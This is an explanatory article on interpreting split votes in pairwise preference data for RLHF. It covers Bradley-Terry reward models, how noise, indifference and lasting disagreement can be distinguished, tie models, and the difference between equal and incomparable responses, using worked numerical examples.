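# Telling indifference apart from opposition in pairwise preference data

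## What can a split vote between two responses mean?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model on people's judgments of its output. It usually starts with pairwise votes. An annotator, normally a person but sometimes another model, reads two responses to one prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many such votes to train a reward model, a separate model that gives a response to a prompt a single numerical score. The language model then writes new responses, and training pushes it towards those the reward model scores highly. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) notes that some newer methods train on the votes directly, without a reward model. These methods still need the same kind of votes.

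Two annotators who see the same two responses often choose different winners. The data then show one vote for each response, but not why the annotators disagreed. One annotator may dislike exactly what the other likes, or they may care about different things. In the second case, a third response could please both, but a developer who treats every split as a conflict will never look for it.

### How votes become scores

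Most reward models rest on a rule that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses. The Bradley-Terry model sets the chance that an annotator picks A over B at

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that one is chosen over the other. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to assign high probability to the votes people cast, by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the dataset. Lambert points out in *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF that only differences matter, so adding ten to every score changes no predicted vote. Lambert treats the formula as an approximation that worked in early RLHF and stayed in use.

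Much of an annotator's judgment is lost before the reward model is trained. Some interfaces ask how much better the winner is, or let annotators declare a tie, meaning that the two responses are equally good. Others force a choice. Whatever the interface, almost everyone reduces the answers to a chosen and a rejected response before training, according to Lambert in *Lecture 8* of the same course. The annotator's reasons are lost too. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) lists helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity among the things an annotator weighs, but the reward model is trained only on the resulting choice.

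To talk about reasons it helps to break a score into parts. An attribute is a quality on which a response can have a score of its own, such as accuracy, detail or layout. Suppose that annotator i attaches a weight to each attribute and that the weighted attribute scores simply add up:

r_i(y) = w_i1 · x_1(y) + w_i2 · x_2(y) + …

Here x_1(y) is how much of the first attribute response y has, and the attribute weight w_i1 is how strongly, and in which direction, that attribute affects annotator i's judgment. A negative weight means that more of the attribute makes the response worse for this annotator. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) and *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) both build personal reward models this way, with one set of features for everyone and separate weights for each person. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language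 Human Feedback* (2026) treats a weighted sum as what an ordinary reward score should ideally approximate, and points out that a single label doesn't show which qualities decided the vote or how much each one counted.

Adding up the weights of a response's features assumes that each weight is fixed, which is sometimes wrong. A reader may want headings in a long answer but find them silly in a short one, so layout has no fixed weight for that reader. The sum is still a good starting point here because it gives "does not care" and "dislikes" exact meanings.

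### Where a split can come from

The simplest explanation is noise. If A and B are nearly equal for an annotator, the vote is close to a coin toss, and two people with identical tastes will split about half the time. Splits also happen when there is a clear favourite. If two annotators have the same weights and A has a lead of 1.8, each picks A 86% of the time, so they still disagree about 24% of the time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how language models should use what they remember about a user, reports a retest in which ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. Over 75 comparisons, they preferred the same response 68% of the time, the rate expected if an annotator picks a favourite 80% of the time, independently on each occasion. Votes of "slightly better" were so unsteady that the researchers tested their models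 only on the "much better" ones. Ten people is a small group, but noise very likely plays some part in larger datasets too.

Annotators can also see the same responses differently. One may take a paragraph of figures for useful detail while the other takes it for padding, or one may catch a factual error that the other misses. Even if they weigh accuracy identically, they may vote for different responses, because x in the formula differs between them while w is the same. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, call this step perception and separate it from prioritisation, the weighing of attributes into an overall choice.

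Judges can split over which response is better even when they almost entirely agree on how the responses differ. In one example, 19 language models compared two home-workout responses and split 8 to 11 over which was better. Yet all 19 found response B more specific, and all 18 whose answer on insight stayed the same when the order of the responses changed found A more insightful. The natural reading is that some judges gave more weight to insight and others to specificity, and that none disliked either quality. The example can't establish this, because a judge that counted specificity against a response would also have chosen A.

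Two annotators oppose each other on an attribute when their weights on it have opposite signs. Jokes are a plausible example. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, extracted recurring features from seven preference datasets and measured which ones were associated with winning. Reddit users favoured informal language and jokes, and slang and colloquial phrasing raised a response's win rate there by 7 percentage points. Annotators in HH-RLHF and PRISM, two collections of votes on chatbot responses, tended to disfavour informal language and jokes. This comparison is between different populations in different settings, though, so it doesn't show two people disagreeing over the same pair.

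Splits involving length are harder to classify as indifference or opposition. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), which sorted split pairs by hand, found that individuals frequently disagree about how long a response should be. But someone who votes for the shorter response may dislike long responses, or may have no view on length and prefer it for another reason, and we can't tell which from the vote alone.

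Several of these causes can act at once, and they often originate outside the annotators. In their literature survey *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) trace annotator disagreement to the data and the task design as well as to the annotators. For example, if a prompt is vague, two annotators with the same tastes who guess differently at what the user wanted will weigh detail differently, but they may agree again on the next prompt.

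### The same votes from two different annotators

A small example shows how much the vote leaves out. Suppose that only detail and layout matter, and that each response gets a score from 0 to 3 on both. Response A is thorough but poorly laid out, so it gets 3 for detail and 1 for layout. Response B is tidy but has little detail, so it gets 1 and 3. Annotator 1 gives detail a weight of 1 and layout a weight of 0.1, so A's weighted total is 3 × 1 + 1 × 0.1 = 3.1 and B's is 1.3. With a lead of 1.8, A is annotator 1's choice 86% of the time.

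Annotator 2 usually picks B, and there are two ways to explain this. In case 1 annotator 2 has weights (0.1, 1): layout matters a lot and detail is mildly welcome. In case 2 the weights are (−0.9, 0): detail is a burden and layout makes no difference. Either way B leads A by 1.8, and either way annotator 2 picks B 86% of the time. (The negative scores in case 2 have no meaning by themselves, since only differences enter the formula.)

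Now somebody writes response C, as thorough as A and as tidy as B.

| Response (detail, layout) | Annotator 1, weights (1, 0.1) | Annotator 2 in case 1, weights (0.1, 1) | Annotator 2 in case 2, weights (−0.9, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (3, 1) | 3.1 | 1.3 | −2.7 |
| B (1, 3) | 1.3 | 3.1 | −0.9 |
| C (3, 3) | 3.3 | 3.3 | −2.7 |

A Pareto improvement on a split pair is a third response that both annotators like at least as much as their own choice and at least one likes more. Annotator 1 chose A and annotator 2 chose B. In case 1, each annotator values their choice at 3.1 and a third response, C, at 3.3, so C is a Pareto improvement. In case 2, annotator 1 again gains 0.2 from C, but annotator 2 falls from −0.9 to −2.7. No other response is a Pareto improvement in case 2 either, because annotator 2 is worse off with any detail above 1, while annotator 1 needs detail of at least 2.8 to like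 a response as much as A, even when the layout is perfect.

More votes on A and B would not help to tell the cases apart, even if each vote were labeled with the annotator's name, because each annotator is equally likely to pick A in both cases. If somebody wrote C, a vote between B and C would help, because annotator 2 picks C 55% of the time in case 1 and 14% in case 2.

### Two meanings of indifference

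An annotator can be indifferent to an attribute, meaning that their weight on it is near zero, or indifferent between two responses, meaning that the responses come out equally good, which is a tie. (A tie differs from incomparability, the judgment that neither response is better but that they are not equal either.) Either kind of indifference can occur without the other. Annotator 1 hardly cares about layout but still has a firm favourite between A and B. Somebody with weights (1, 1) cares a great deal about both attributes but gives A and B 4 points each, because the two concerns cancel out. Indifference to an attribute can also produce a tie. In case 2, annotator 2 doesn't care about layout and therefore finds A and C equally bad, since they differ only in layout.

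A weight near zero can mean that a person ignored an attribute or that they considered it and cared only a little. Researchers who study choices between jobs and products call the first case attribute non-attendance and represent it with a weight of exactly zero. In *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia*, Arora, Quaife and colleagues (2022) had 404 health workers choose between jobs that differed in six attributes, including salary, workload and training. Estimated non-attendance fell once the statistical model allowed for ordinary variation in taste, so simpler models had been counting some weak interest as none. The distinction is mostly unimportant when searching for a response like C, because neither kind of annotator would oppose a better layout. It would matter if an annotator who skipped over the layout in a hurry would dislike it after looking properly.

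### What to do about a split

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider three ways for a developer to respond to disagreement: average it away as noise, personalise, or ask the annotators for more information. They prove that anonymous votes are not enough to determine which is right, and identify which extra labels would be enough. But their model has no attributes, so it treats Cases 1 and 2 alike, as disagreement that would recur if the same people voted again, and they advise personalising in both.

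The usual pipeline averages votes, which works when the disagreement is noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists, among the pipeline's hidden assumptions, that pooling votes from annotators who disagree recovers the true signal. If the split came from two coin tosses, more votes would settle the matter. In the example, equal numbers of votes from annotators 1 and 2 leave A and B tied, however many are collected. If a developer knew the annotators' weights and averaged those instead, the result in case 1 would be (0.55, 0.55), and C would rightly score highest. In case 2 it would be (0.05, 0.05), because the liking and the dislike of detail nearly cancel. The slight liking that remains would still put C on top, by 0.1. A language model trained hard on this score would learn to produce a response that annotator 2 likes no better than A.

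Personalising means scoring responses separately for each annotator. In case 2 this is the best available remedy, giving A to annotator 1 and B to annotator 2. In case 1, the same assignment gives each annotator 3.1, when C would give each of them 3.3. A personalised model that could write new responses might produce C for both, but a single shared model could serve them equally well.

Personal reward models also need to be able to represent dislike. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) compared a method that allows negative weights with LoRe, an earlier method that does not. They invented users with known tastes and gave each method a single direction along which to score responses. LoRe predicted 51% of new votes correctly, about chance, because it could not represent a user who dislikes what another likes. The method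 with signed weights reached 89%. LoRe caught up when it had a second direction, which could point the opposite way. On two real datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, personal weights brought no reliable gain over a single shared score. The method may have missed weak or unusual individual preferences, but the result suggests that personalising is harder with real users than with invented ones.

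In case 1, the remedy is to look for a better response. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automate this search in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*. When two objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, favour different responses, their method has the language model write candidates for a third, keeps one that it estimates to beat both originals on every objective, and trains on that. This requirement is stricter than a Pareto improvement on a split pair, and C would fail it because C only equals A on detail. A more serious difference is that their objectives are attributes rather than people. In case 2, C is also at least as detailed and as well laid out as A and B, but annotator 2 would still prefer B. A response that gains on every attribute is safe to offer to everyone only if no annotator has a negative weight on any attribute.

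## Can noise, ties and lasting disagreement be told apart from votes alone?

Searching for a response like C only makes sense if the split reflects something stable about the annotators. If A and B shared the votes because every vote was a coin toss, there is no disagreement to resolve. Saravanan and colleagues work out how far votes on a single pair can distinguish these cases. Their results do not rely on the Bradley-Terry formula and hold whatever people's reasons for voting.

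### Three quantities behind one share of the vote

Suppose that an annotator who reads A and B has one of three reactions: A is better, B is better, or neither. "Neither" covers ties, refusals and incomparability. The reaction may change from one reading to the next, so we describe an annotator with two numbers: u, the chance of reacting with "neither", and m, the chance of preferring A minus the chance of preferring B. An annotator who always prefers A has m = 1, and one who prefers A 70% of the time and B the rest has m = 0.4.

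Three quantities then describe the whole population of annotators on this pair:

- the average direction μ, which is the mean of m;
- the lasting disagreement τ, which is the variance of m from one annotator to another;
- the non-binary mass α, which is the mean of u.

The variance τ measures how much annotators differ from each other, not how inconsistently each one votes. It is 0 if all annotators have the same m, even if their individual votes are erratic, and 1 if half always prefer A and the other half always prefer B.

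Many interfaces force a choice. The model assumes that an annotator with no preference then tosses a fair coin. The chance of a vote for A is the chance of preferring A, which is (1 − u + m)/2, plus u/2 from the coin. The sum is (1 + m)/2, and u has dropped out. Averaging over annotators gives

P(vote for A) = (1 + μ)/2.

If every anonymous label comes from a different person, this is all the information the votes on the pair contain. More votes make the estimate of μ more precise but add no information about τ or α.

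The other two quantities do have limits. An annotator has a preference only with probability 1 − u, so m lies between −(1 − u) and 1 − u. Averaging gives α ≤ 1 − |μ|. Because m lies between −1 and 1, m² is at most |m|, and so at most 1 − u. The mean of m² is τ + μ², so τ ≤ 1 − α − μ². Saravanan and colleagues prove that every combination within these limits can occur. If A gets 70% of the votes, for example, μ is 0.4, α can be anything up to 0.6, and τ can be anything up to 0.84 − α. That 70% could arise because all annotators lean towards A to the same degree, because 70% always prefer A and 30% always prefer B, or because 40% always prefer A and the other 60% have no preference and toss coins.

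An even split leaves the most room. The table shows three populations that all divide 50:50 between A and B.

| Population | Votes for A | Two annotators disagree | One annotator, asked twice, disagrees with himself or herself | Abstains if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers (τ = 0, α = 0) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A, half always B (τ = 1, α = 0) | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
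| Nobody has a preference (τ = 0, α = 1) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A developer who has only anonymous votes, however many, can do no better than guess between any two of these populations. Any rule the developer uses has error rates in the two populations that add up to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time in at least one of them.

It is optimistic to assume that undecided annotators choose as if by flipping a fair coin. If they tend to pick the first response or the longer one, the votes no longer determine even μ. For example, A could get 70% of the votes if 40% of annotators have no preference and pick A by default, while the other 60% have a preference and split evenly.

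### Asking twice and allowing abstention

The last two columns of the table suggest the remedies. One is to ask the same annotator about the same pair again. Call the two votes Y₁ and Y₂, each +1 for A and −1 for B. For a given annotator, each vote averages m, and if the votes are independent, their product averages m². Across the population, the product therefore averages τ + μ². Subtracting μ² leaves τ, which is the covariance of the two votes across the population.

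τ is easier to interpret as twice the difference between two rates of disagreement. Two annotators drawn at random disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2, while an annotator disagrees with their own earlier vote with probability (1 − μ² − τ)/2.

This depends on the second vote being a fresh judgment. An annotator who remembers the first answer and repeats it for consistency will make noise look like lasting disagreement, so it helps to leave a few days between the votes. Saravanan and colleagues point out that τ also picks up stable differences in how people understand the task, so a large τ doesn't necessarily reflect a difference in taste. For example, two annotators who read the instructions differently will disagree again on the second vote.

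The other remedy is to let annotators abstain. The share who do is α, and μ is the share who choose A minus the share who choose B. Abstentions do not help estimate τ, because the wavering population and the divided one both produce an even split with no abstentions. Repeated votes, in turn, cannot separate wavering from having no preference. A developer who wants both α and τ needs both kinds of label, or can ask the same annotators twice, letting them abstain each time. Asking twice also shows whether the same people abstain each time, and whether they lean towards A or B when they do choose.

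### How many labels it takes

Saravanan and colleagues use these quantities in a rule for choosing among the three responses to a split. If α is above a threshold, the developer asks for more information. If α is low, the developer personalises when τ is above its own threshold and averages when τ is also low.

A simulation tested the rule on 360 pairs, 120 for each correct decision, with both thresholds at 0.15. Pairs that called for averaging had τ and α at 0.02. Pairs that called for personalisation had τ raised to 0.35, and those that called for more information had α raised to 0.35. All three groups had the same values of μ, so single votes could not distinguish them. Every pair got 512 single votes, plus 2 to 64 double votes (two votes by one annotator on the same pair) and an equal number of labels that allowed abstention. With single votes alone, the rule was right a third of the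 time, no better than guessing. Adding double votes identified the pairs with lasting disagreement but treated the undecided ones as noise. Adding labels with an abstain option identified the undecided pairs but treated lasting disagreement as noise. Only the combination recovered all three groups.

The simulation draws its votes from the model the theorems assume, so it checks the algebra and not the behaviour of real annotators. Some errors are unavoidable at these sample sizes even when the model holds. The paper's variance formula gives a standard error of about 0.12 for an estimate of τ from 64 double votes. Noise pairs in the simulation lie only 0.13 below the threshold, so about one in seven would look like lasting disagreement.

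The paper also gives sample sizes that guarantee correct decisions. Let Γ be the smallest distance between any true τ or α and its threshold, Q the number of pairs, and δ the acceptable chance of getting any pair wrong. For each pair it is enough to have

- (32/Γ²) · ln(6Q/δ) double votes,
- (128/Γ²) · ln(6Q/δ) single votes, and
- (2/Γ²) · ln(6Q/δ) labels with an abstain option.

For one pair, with a margin of 0.2 and a 5% chance of error, the required numbers are about 3,830 for double votes, 15,320 for single votes and 240 for labels with an abstain option. Being right about 1,000 pairs at once takes about 2.4 times as many labels per pair. Estimating the non-binary mass takes far fewer labels than estimating τ because the developer observes that share directly, whereas τ is a difference between two estimates.

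Developers normally collect a handful of votes on a pair, not thousands. But the formulas give worst-case guarantees, so these numbers are sufficient and far fewer votes will often do. The proof assumes only that votes lie between −1 and 1. It also requires each estimate to fall within half the margin, although anything less than the full margin would be enough, and this alone quadruples the numbers. A normal approximation suggests that about 70 double votes would put τ on the right side of its threshold 95% of the time, if single votes are plentiful. Having 70 people judge one pair twice is feasible for a small calibration study, but not for every pair in a training set.

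Pooling across pairs greatly reduces the number of labels needed per pair, at least for estimating the average τ. The difference between the two disagreement rates is τ/2 on every pair, so its average over many pairs is half the average τ. Three labels per pair are enough, two from one randomly chosen annotator and one from another. With 2,000 pairs, the standard error on the average τ would be about 0.03, even if the pairs differ.

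To apply a pooled average to a single pair, the developer has to assume that pairs of some kind, such as those on the same topic or with the same difference in length, have similar values of τ. An average of 0.3 could mean that τ is 0.3 for every pair, or that it is 0.6 for half the pairs and 0 for the rest, and these cases call for different treatment. Predicting τ with a model from the text of the prompt and responses requires the same assumption, though it is less visible.

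### What repeats reveal about A, B and C

Suppose half of a large group of annotators vote like annotator 1 in the earlier example and half like annotator 2. Annotators like 1 pick A 86% of the time, so their m is 0.72, and for annotators like 2 it is −0.72. The average direction is 0 and τ is 0.72², or about 0.51. Two annotators drawn at random disagree half the time, while one annotator asked twice gives different answers only 24% of the time. With pure noise the two rates would be equal, so repeated votes show that noise is not the whole explanation.

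We can't tell from votes alone whether annotator 2 cares about layout (case 1) or dislikes detail (case 2), because τ is 0.51 in both cases. Adding an abstain option doesn't help if people abstain when two responses are close for them, because annotator 2 would then abstain equally often in both cases.

Votes on C and B separate the cases and also determine the weights. A has 2 points more detail than B and 2 points less layout, so annotator 2's voting rate on A and B shows only that the weight on layout exceeds the weight on detail by 0.9, which fits infinitely many combinations of weights. C and B differ only in detail, again by 2 points, so half of C's lead over B is the weight on detail, and adding 0.9 gives the weight on layout.

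If an annotator's score is a weighted sum of known features, the annotator's voting rates determine the weights once the pairs differ in as many independent directions as there are features (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024, *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*). Two attributes, for example, need two suitable pairs. A reward model has far more features, and Chidambaram and colleagues regard the number of varied votes needed from each person as the main obstacle.

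### Who agrees with whom

Solving for weights this way requires knowing which votes came from the same person. Most of the information that anonymous labels lose is in these links. *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* (Oh and Shah, 2014) gives an example of this loss with two populations. In the first, half the annotators rank four items a, b, c, d and the other half rank them b, a, d, c. In the second, half rank them b, a, c, d and the other half a, b, d, c. Both populations split evenly on a against b and on c against d, and everyone puts a and b above c and d. Rankings of any three items also match. For example, if the items are a, b and c, half of each population ranks them a, b, c and the other half b, a, c.

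The difference matters if, for example, a and b are the long and short versions of a good answer, and c and d are the long and short versions of a poor one. In the first population, half the annotators always prefer the longer version and half always prefer the shorter, so they oppose each other on length. In the second, nobody consistently prefers one length. Those who prefer the long version of the good answer prefer the short version of the poor one, and the rest do the reverse. Anonymous votes from the two populations would look the same to a developer. Two linked votes from each annotator would distinguish them, because people who choose a over b also choose c over d in the first population, but d over c in the second.

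Oh and Shah prove that links of this kind are enough under certain conditions. They assume a limited number of annotator types, each with its own scores, and several votes from every annotator. An algorithm can then recover the types and their shares of the population if the types differ enough and the compared pairs connect all the items.

However, anonymous votes can sometimes be enough if they cover many pairs among the same responses. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* that when a population has two types of annotator, each following a Bradley-Terry model, anonymous pairwise votes on five or more items almost always determine both sets of scores. This is plausible because five items form ten pairs, which provide ten vote shares for nine unknowns: four score differences for each type and the size of one type. Four items provide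 only six vote shares for seven unknowns.

The exceptions are rare (they form a set of measure zero), but one of them is the situation of interest here. Suppose that half the annotators have weights β and the other half have the opposite weights, −β. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that, on any pair, one half chooses the first response with probability σ(z) and the other half with probability σ(−z). These probabilities add up to 1, so every pair divides 50:50, just as it would if all the weights were zero. A population in perfect opposition on every attribute therefore produces the same anonymous votes as a population that is indifferent to all of them. Real populations will not balance so exactly, but when they come close, a developer would need a very large number of votes to see the difference. The theorem also assumes exact vote shares and only two types, and a prompt with two responses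 gives one vote share instead of ten.

### Choosing the best of three

Chidambaram and colleagues propose a different kind of label, in which annotators see three responses and choose the best. They call this a "ternary" preference in their subtitle, but Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, use the word for comparisons of two responses in which the annotator may declare a tie.

Adding a third response can reveal opposition even in anonymous data with one choice per person. Suppose three responses differ only in detail and score 1, 2 and 3 for it. If nobody cares about detail, each response gets a third of the choices. If half the annotators have a weight of 1 on detail and half have −1, votes between any two of the responses still split evenly. But when all three are offered together, the middle one gets only 24%, because annotators who like detail mostly choose the most detailed response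 and those who dislike it mostly choose the least detailed.

The general theorem, which Chidambaram and colleagues take from econometrics, is that such choices determine the whole distribution of weights in the population. It requires an unlimited number of annotators, responses whose features vary in every direction, and responses assigned to annotators independently of their tastes. It also assumes that scores are weighted sums of known features. This is why it does not contradict Oh and Shah, whose two populations match even on three-way rankings. Their four items are fixed and have no features in common, so votes on one set of items give no information about tastes on another. Even where the theorem applies, the choices reveal how common each set of weights is but not who holds it, so a developer could learn that a third of annotators dislike detail without knowing which third.

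The gains so far are modest in practice. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with three invented personalities, two of them exact opposites, who each made a single choice between short self-descriptions such as "act wild and crazy". Their method alternates between guessing each user's type and training a separate language model for each type. Replacing pairs with best-of-three choices raised accuracy for the opposed personalities from 51.5% to 58.4% and from 55.0% to 58.4%, but lowered it for the third from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained on plentiful data with the true types reached 76%, 77% and 71%. Some of the improvement may come from the extra information in a choice among three rather than two.

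Knowing the distribution of weights would also give the average reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that developers cannot learn even this average from anonymous pairwise votes when annotators differ.

### Hard comparisons or different tastes?

In the Bradley-Terry model, noise depends only on how far one option leads the other. But people can also vote erratically because two options are hard to compare, even if one is much better for them. Economists also find it difficult to separate hard comparisons from differences between people when choices are pooled. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, offers a test that does this without tracking individuals.

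The test looks at three or more options together. In an experiment on snacks, 84% of choices favoured KitKat over M&M's, 58% favoured M&M's over Fruit Snacks, and 61% favoured KitKat over Fruit Snacks. If one set of scores explained all the votes, KitKat's share against Fruit Snacks would have to exceed its 84% share against M&M's. Si shows that a population of people who never waver can produce the same figures, so they don't establish that chocolate and fruit are hard to compare. In that population, 58% rank KitKat first and Fruit Snacks last, 39% rank Fruit Snacks first, and the remaining 3% put Fruit Snacks between the two chocolates.

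More generally, Si asks whether the observed vote shares are a weighted average of shares that individuals could produce if all comparisons were equally hard. Some patterns fail this test. If 90% of votes favour A over B and 90% favour B over C, at least 80% must favour A over C in any such population, so a share of 60% means some comparisons are harder than others. Other patterns can arise only if people have different tastes. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes, no single ranking fits, but three equal-sized groups with different rankings can produce these shares.

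Si applied the test to the snack data and to an experiment in which people judged how similar images were. In both, differences between people were enough to explain the departures from a single set of scores, and explained them better than hard comparisons did. The explanation based on differences between people also ruled out more randomly generated data than the one based on hard comparisons, so its better fit was not due to greater flexibility. Hard comparisons may still have played a part in either experiment, but they aren't needed to explain the data.

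The test is attractive for preference data because it works on anonymous votes. But it needs votes on every pair among at least three responses to the same prompt, so it cannot be used where annotators saw only A and B. It also shows only that tastes differ. The people who rank Fruit Snacks first might dislike chocolate, or they might like it but care more about fruit.

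## How can an annotator show that two responses are equal and not just hard to compare?

When an annotator abstains, the developer learns that the annotator has no favourite, but not why. The annotator may find responses A and B equally good, or may see an advantage in each and be unable to say which matters more. An annotator torn between A's detail and B's layout would probably welcome a response with both, while one who finds the two equally good may see nothing in either that the other lacks.

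### Four answers instead of two

Economists usually assume that preferences are complete, meaning that a person faced with two options either prefers one or is indifferent. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness*, reject this assumption and argue that choices can reveal whether somebody is indifferent or indecisive. Their distinction leaves four possible answers to a comparison:

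- A is better;
- B is better;
- A and B are equally good (a tie);
- none of these holds (incomparability).

There is some evidence that people need the fourth answer. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues found that people who could put off a choice chose more consistently than people who had to decide. Incomplete preferences also explained their combined choices and deferrals better than the standard model of rational choice did. The experiment was not about chatbot responses, so it doesn't show how common incomparable pairs are in preference data.

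### The small-improvement test

Annotators may not use the words "equal" and "incomparable" as the developer intends. Eliaz and Ok's method avoids this problem by relying on choices. Suppose an annotator prefers neither A nor B. The developer improves A slightly, but enough for the annotator to notice, and asks the annotator to compare the new version with B. If A and B were equally good, the improved A should win, because anything better than A is also better than anything equal to A. If they were incomparable, the improved A need not win.

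In the earlier example, the scores for detail and layout are A = (3, 1) and B = (1, 3). Improving A's layout raises its layout score to 1.2. The table gives the totals under three sets of weights.

| Weights (detail, layout) | A (3, 1) | Improved A (3, 1.2) | B (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 2.00 | 2.10 | 2.00 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 2.40 | 2.46 | 1.60 |
| (0.3, 0.7) | 1.60 | 1.74 | 2.40 |

An annotator with fixed weights of (0.5, 0.5) finds A and B equal and prefers the improved A to both. Another annotator considers every weighting from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.3, 0.7) reasonable and calls a response better only if it wins under all of them. For this annotator, the improved A beats the original A, but neither version is comparable with B, because B still wins when layout gets the most weight. A's layout score would have to reach about 2.14 for A to beat B under every weighting in that range.

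The blog post *A Madness to Her Method* (2010) describes Eliaz and Ok's example of a Mrs. Watson, who picks one item for her two children to share. One child ranks the items y, z, x and the other ranks them x, y, z. Both prefer y to z, so she can confidently choose y over z. But they disagree about whether x is better than y or z, so replacing z with the better alternative y does not settle whether x is better.

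Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, apply the same idea to repeated choices by one person. In their example, the person picks x half the time against y and half the time against z, yet always picks y over z. Indifference can't explain this, because somebody who found x equal to both y and z would also find y equal to z. This reasoning requires all the votes to come from one person. If half the annotators firmly prefer A to B, half firmly prefer B to A, and all of them like the improvement, their pooled votes could show the same pattern without anyone being undecided.

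Noise in real votes also makes the test harder to run. Ok and Tserenjigmid's formal criterion depends only on whether a person ever chooses an option. An annotator who follows the Bradley-Terry model has some chance of choosing any option, so they would always pass as indifferent. Ok and Tserenjigmid therefore treat the criterion as necessary but not sufficient. With noisy votes, it makes more sense to compare win rates. If A and B have equal scores in the Bradley-Terry model, the improved A must beat B exactly as often as it beats the original A. If it beats the original A far more often than it beats B, a single score per response cannot explain this person's votes.

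A very small improvement would take too many votes to detect. For the annotator with fixed weights, raising A's layout to 1.2 gives a lead of 0.1, so the improved A beats B only 52.5% of the time. One person would have to vote about 1,600 times before the excess over 50% was twice its standard error. Raising A's layout to 2 gives a lead of 0.5 and needs only about 65 votes, and the torn annotator would still be torn, because 2 is below 2.14. The developer therefore needs an improvement that is large enough to detect but too small to settle the conflict, and doesn't know in advance what size that is.

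The test can also fail because of imperfect perception. Suppose an annotator uses one fixed scale but notices only differences above some threshold. If B is ahead of A by less than the threshold, a just noticeable improvement to A may not give it a noticeable lead over B. Doubling the improvement solves this, because A then gains more than twice the threshold and leads B by more than the threshold. If the annotator still cannot decide, the cause is probably a conflict between attributes.

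### What a tie button records

Statisticians extended the Bradley-Terry model to ties more than fifty years ago. Let d be A's lead, r(A) − r(B). Rao and Kupper (1967) reasoned that judges may not perceive small differences, so they required the lead to clear a threshold t:

P(A wins) = σ(d − t), P(B wins) = σ(−d − t), and the rest are ties.

Davidson (1970) instead made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. The three probabilities are then proportional to

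e^(d/2) for A, e^(−d/2) for B, and 2ν for a tie,

where ν sets how common ties are. Both models make ties likeliest when scores are equal, and both reduce to Bradley-Terry when t or ν is 0.

The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models differ in how they split the votes that aren't ties. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) set the parameters so that equal responses tie half the time. When A's score is 1.8 higher than B's, the Rao-Kupper model then gives A 67%, B 5% and a tie 28%, while Davidson's gives 51%, 8% and 41%. The ratio of A's wins to B's is about 6 to 1 in Davidson's model, as in Bradley-Terry, but rises to about 13 to 1 in Rao-Kupper.

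Chen and colleagues built both models into direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on votes. DPO scores a response by how much training has raised its log-probability, multiplied by a constant. Training on a clear vote raises the winner's score relative to the loser's, and the two new versions of DPO also train on ties by pulling the two scores together.

The experiments covered translation and summarisation. For translation, a language model translated each sentence 32 times, and an automatic quality metric scored the results. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tie. Adding ties to the training data made the output of ordinary DPO worse. It did not harm the new variants of DPO, and the models trained with them stayed closer to the starting model at a similar level of performance. The Rao-Kupper variant also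 learned to recognise ties. It identified 72% of ties among new translation pairs, compared with 33% for ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs, but its accuracy on clear pairs fell from 87% to 75%.

Guo and colleagues used the Rao-Kupper form with two other language models. On a dataset of human votes, including 17% ties raised their method's accuracy on held-out data from 76.8% to 78.5% but lowered that of ordinary DPO from 77.5% to 76.3%. On UltraFeedback, which has ratings from the language model GPT-4, including 20% ties lowered the accuracy of both methods. Some of the benefit of their method doesn't come from ties. When one of the language models was trained on data without ties, their method still averaged 71.0% on six standard benchmarks, compared with 66.2% for DPO, presumably because the threshold requires each preferred response to win by a wider margin.

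These experiments show that training can use ties, but their ties do not distinguish equal responses from responses that are each better on a different quality. In Guo and colleagues' UltraFeedback data, two responses tie if they have the same weighted total over several qualities, including helpfulness and truthfulness. In one tied pair, two answers about the dancer Ninette de Valois differ only in order and format. But a helpful response with errors could also tie with an accurate one that is less helpful. The ties in Chen and colleagues' translation data likewise came from a single quality score.

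A single "no preference" button would not separate annotators who find two responses equal from those who are torn between them. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which people put off choosing more often when the options were in conflict, and others in which they did so when the options were similarly attractive. If a model with one score per response gives A and B equal scores because of a tie label, and gives an improved A a higher score than A, it must also rank the improved A above B. That ranking could be false for a torn annotator, who might still be unable to choose between the improved A and B.

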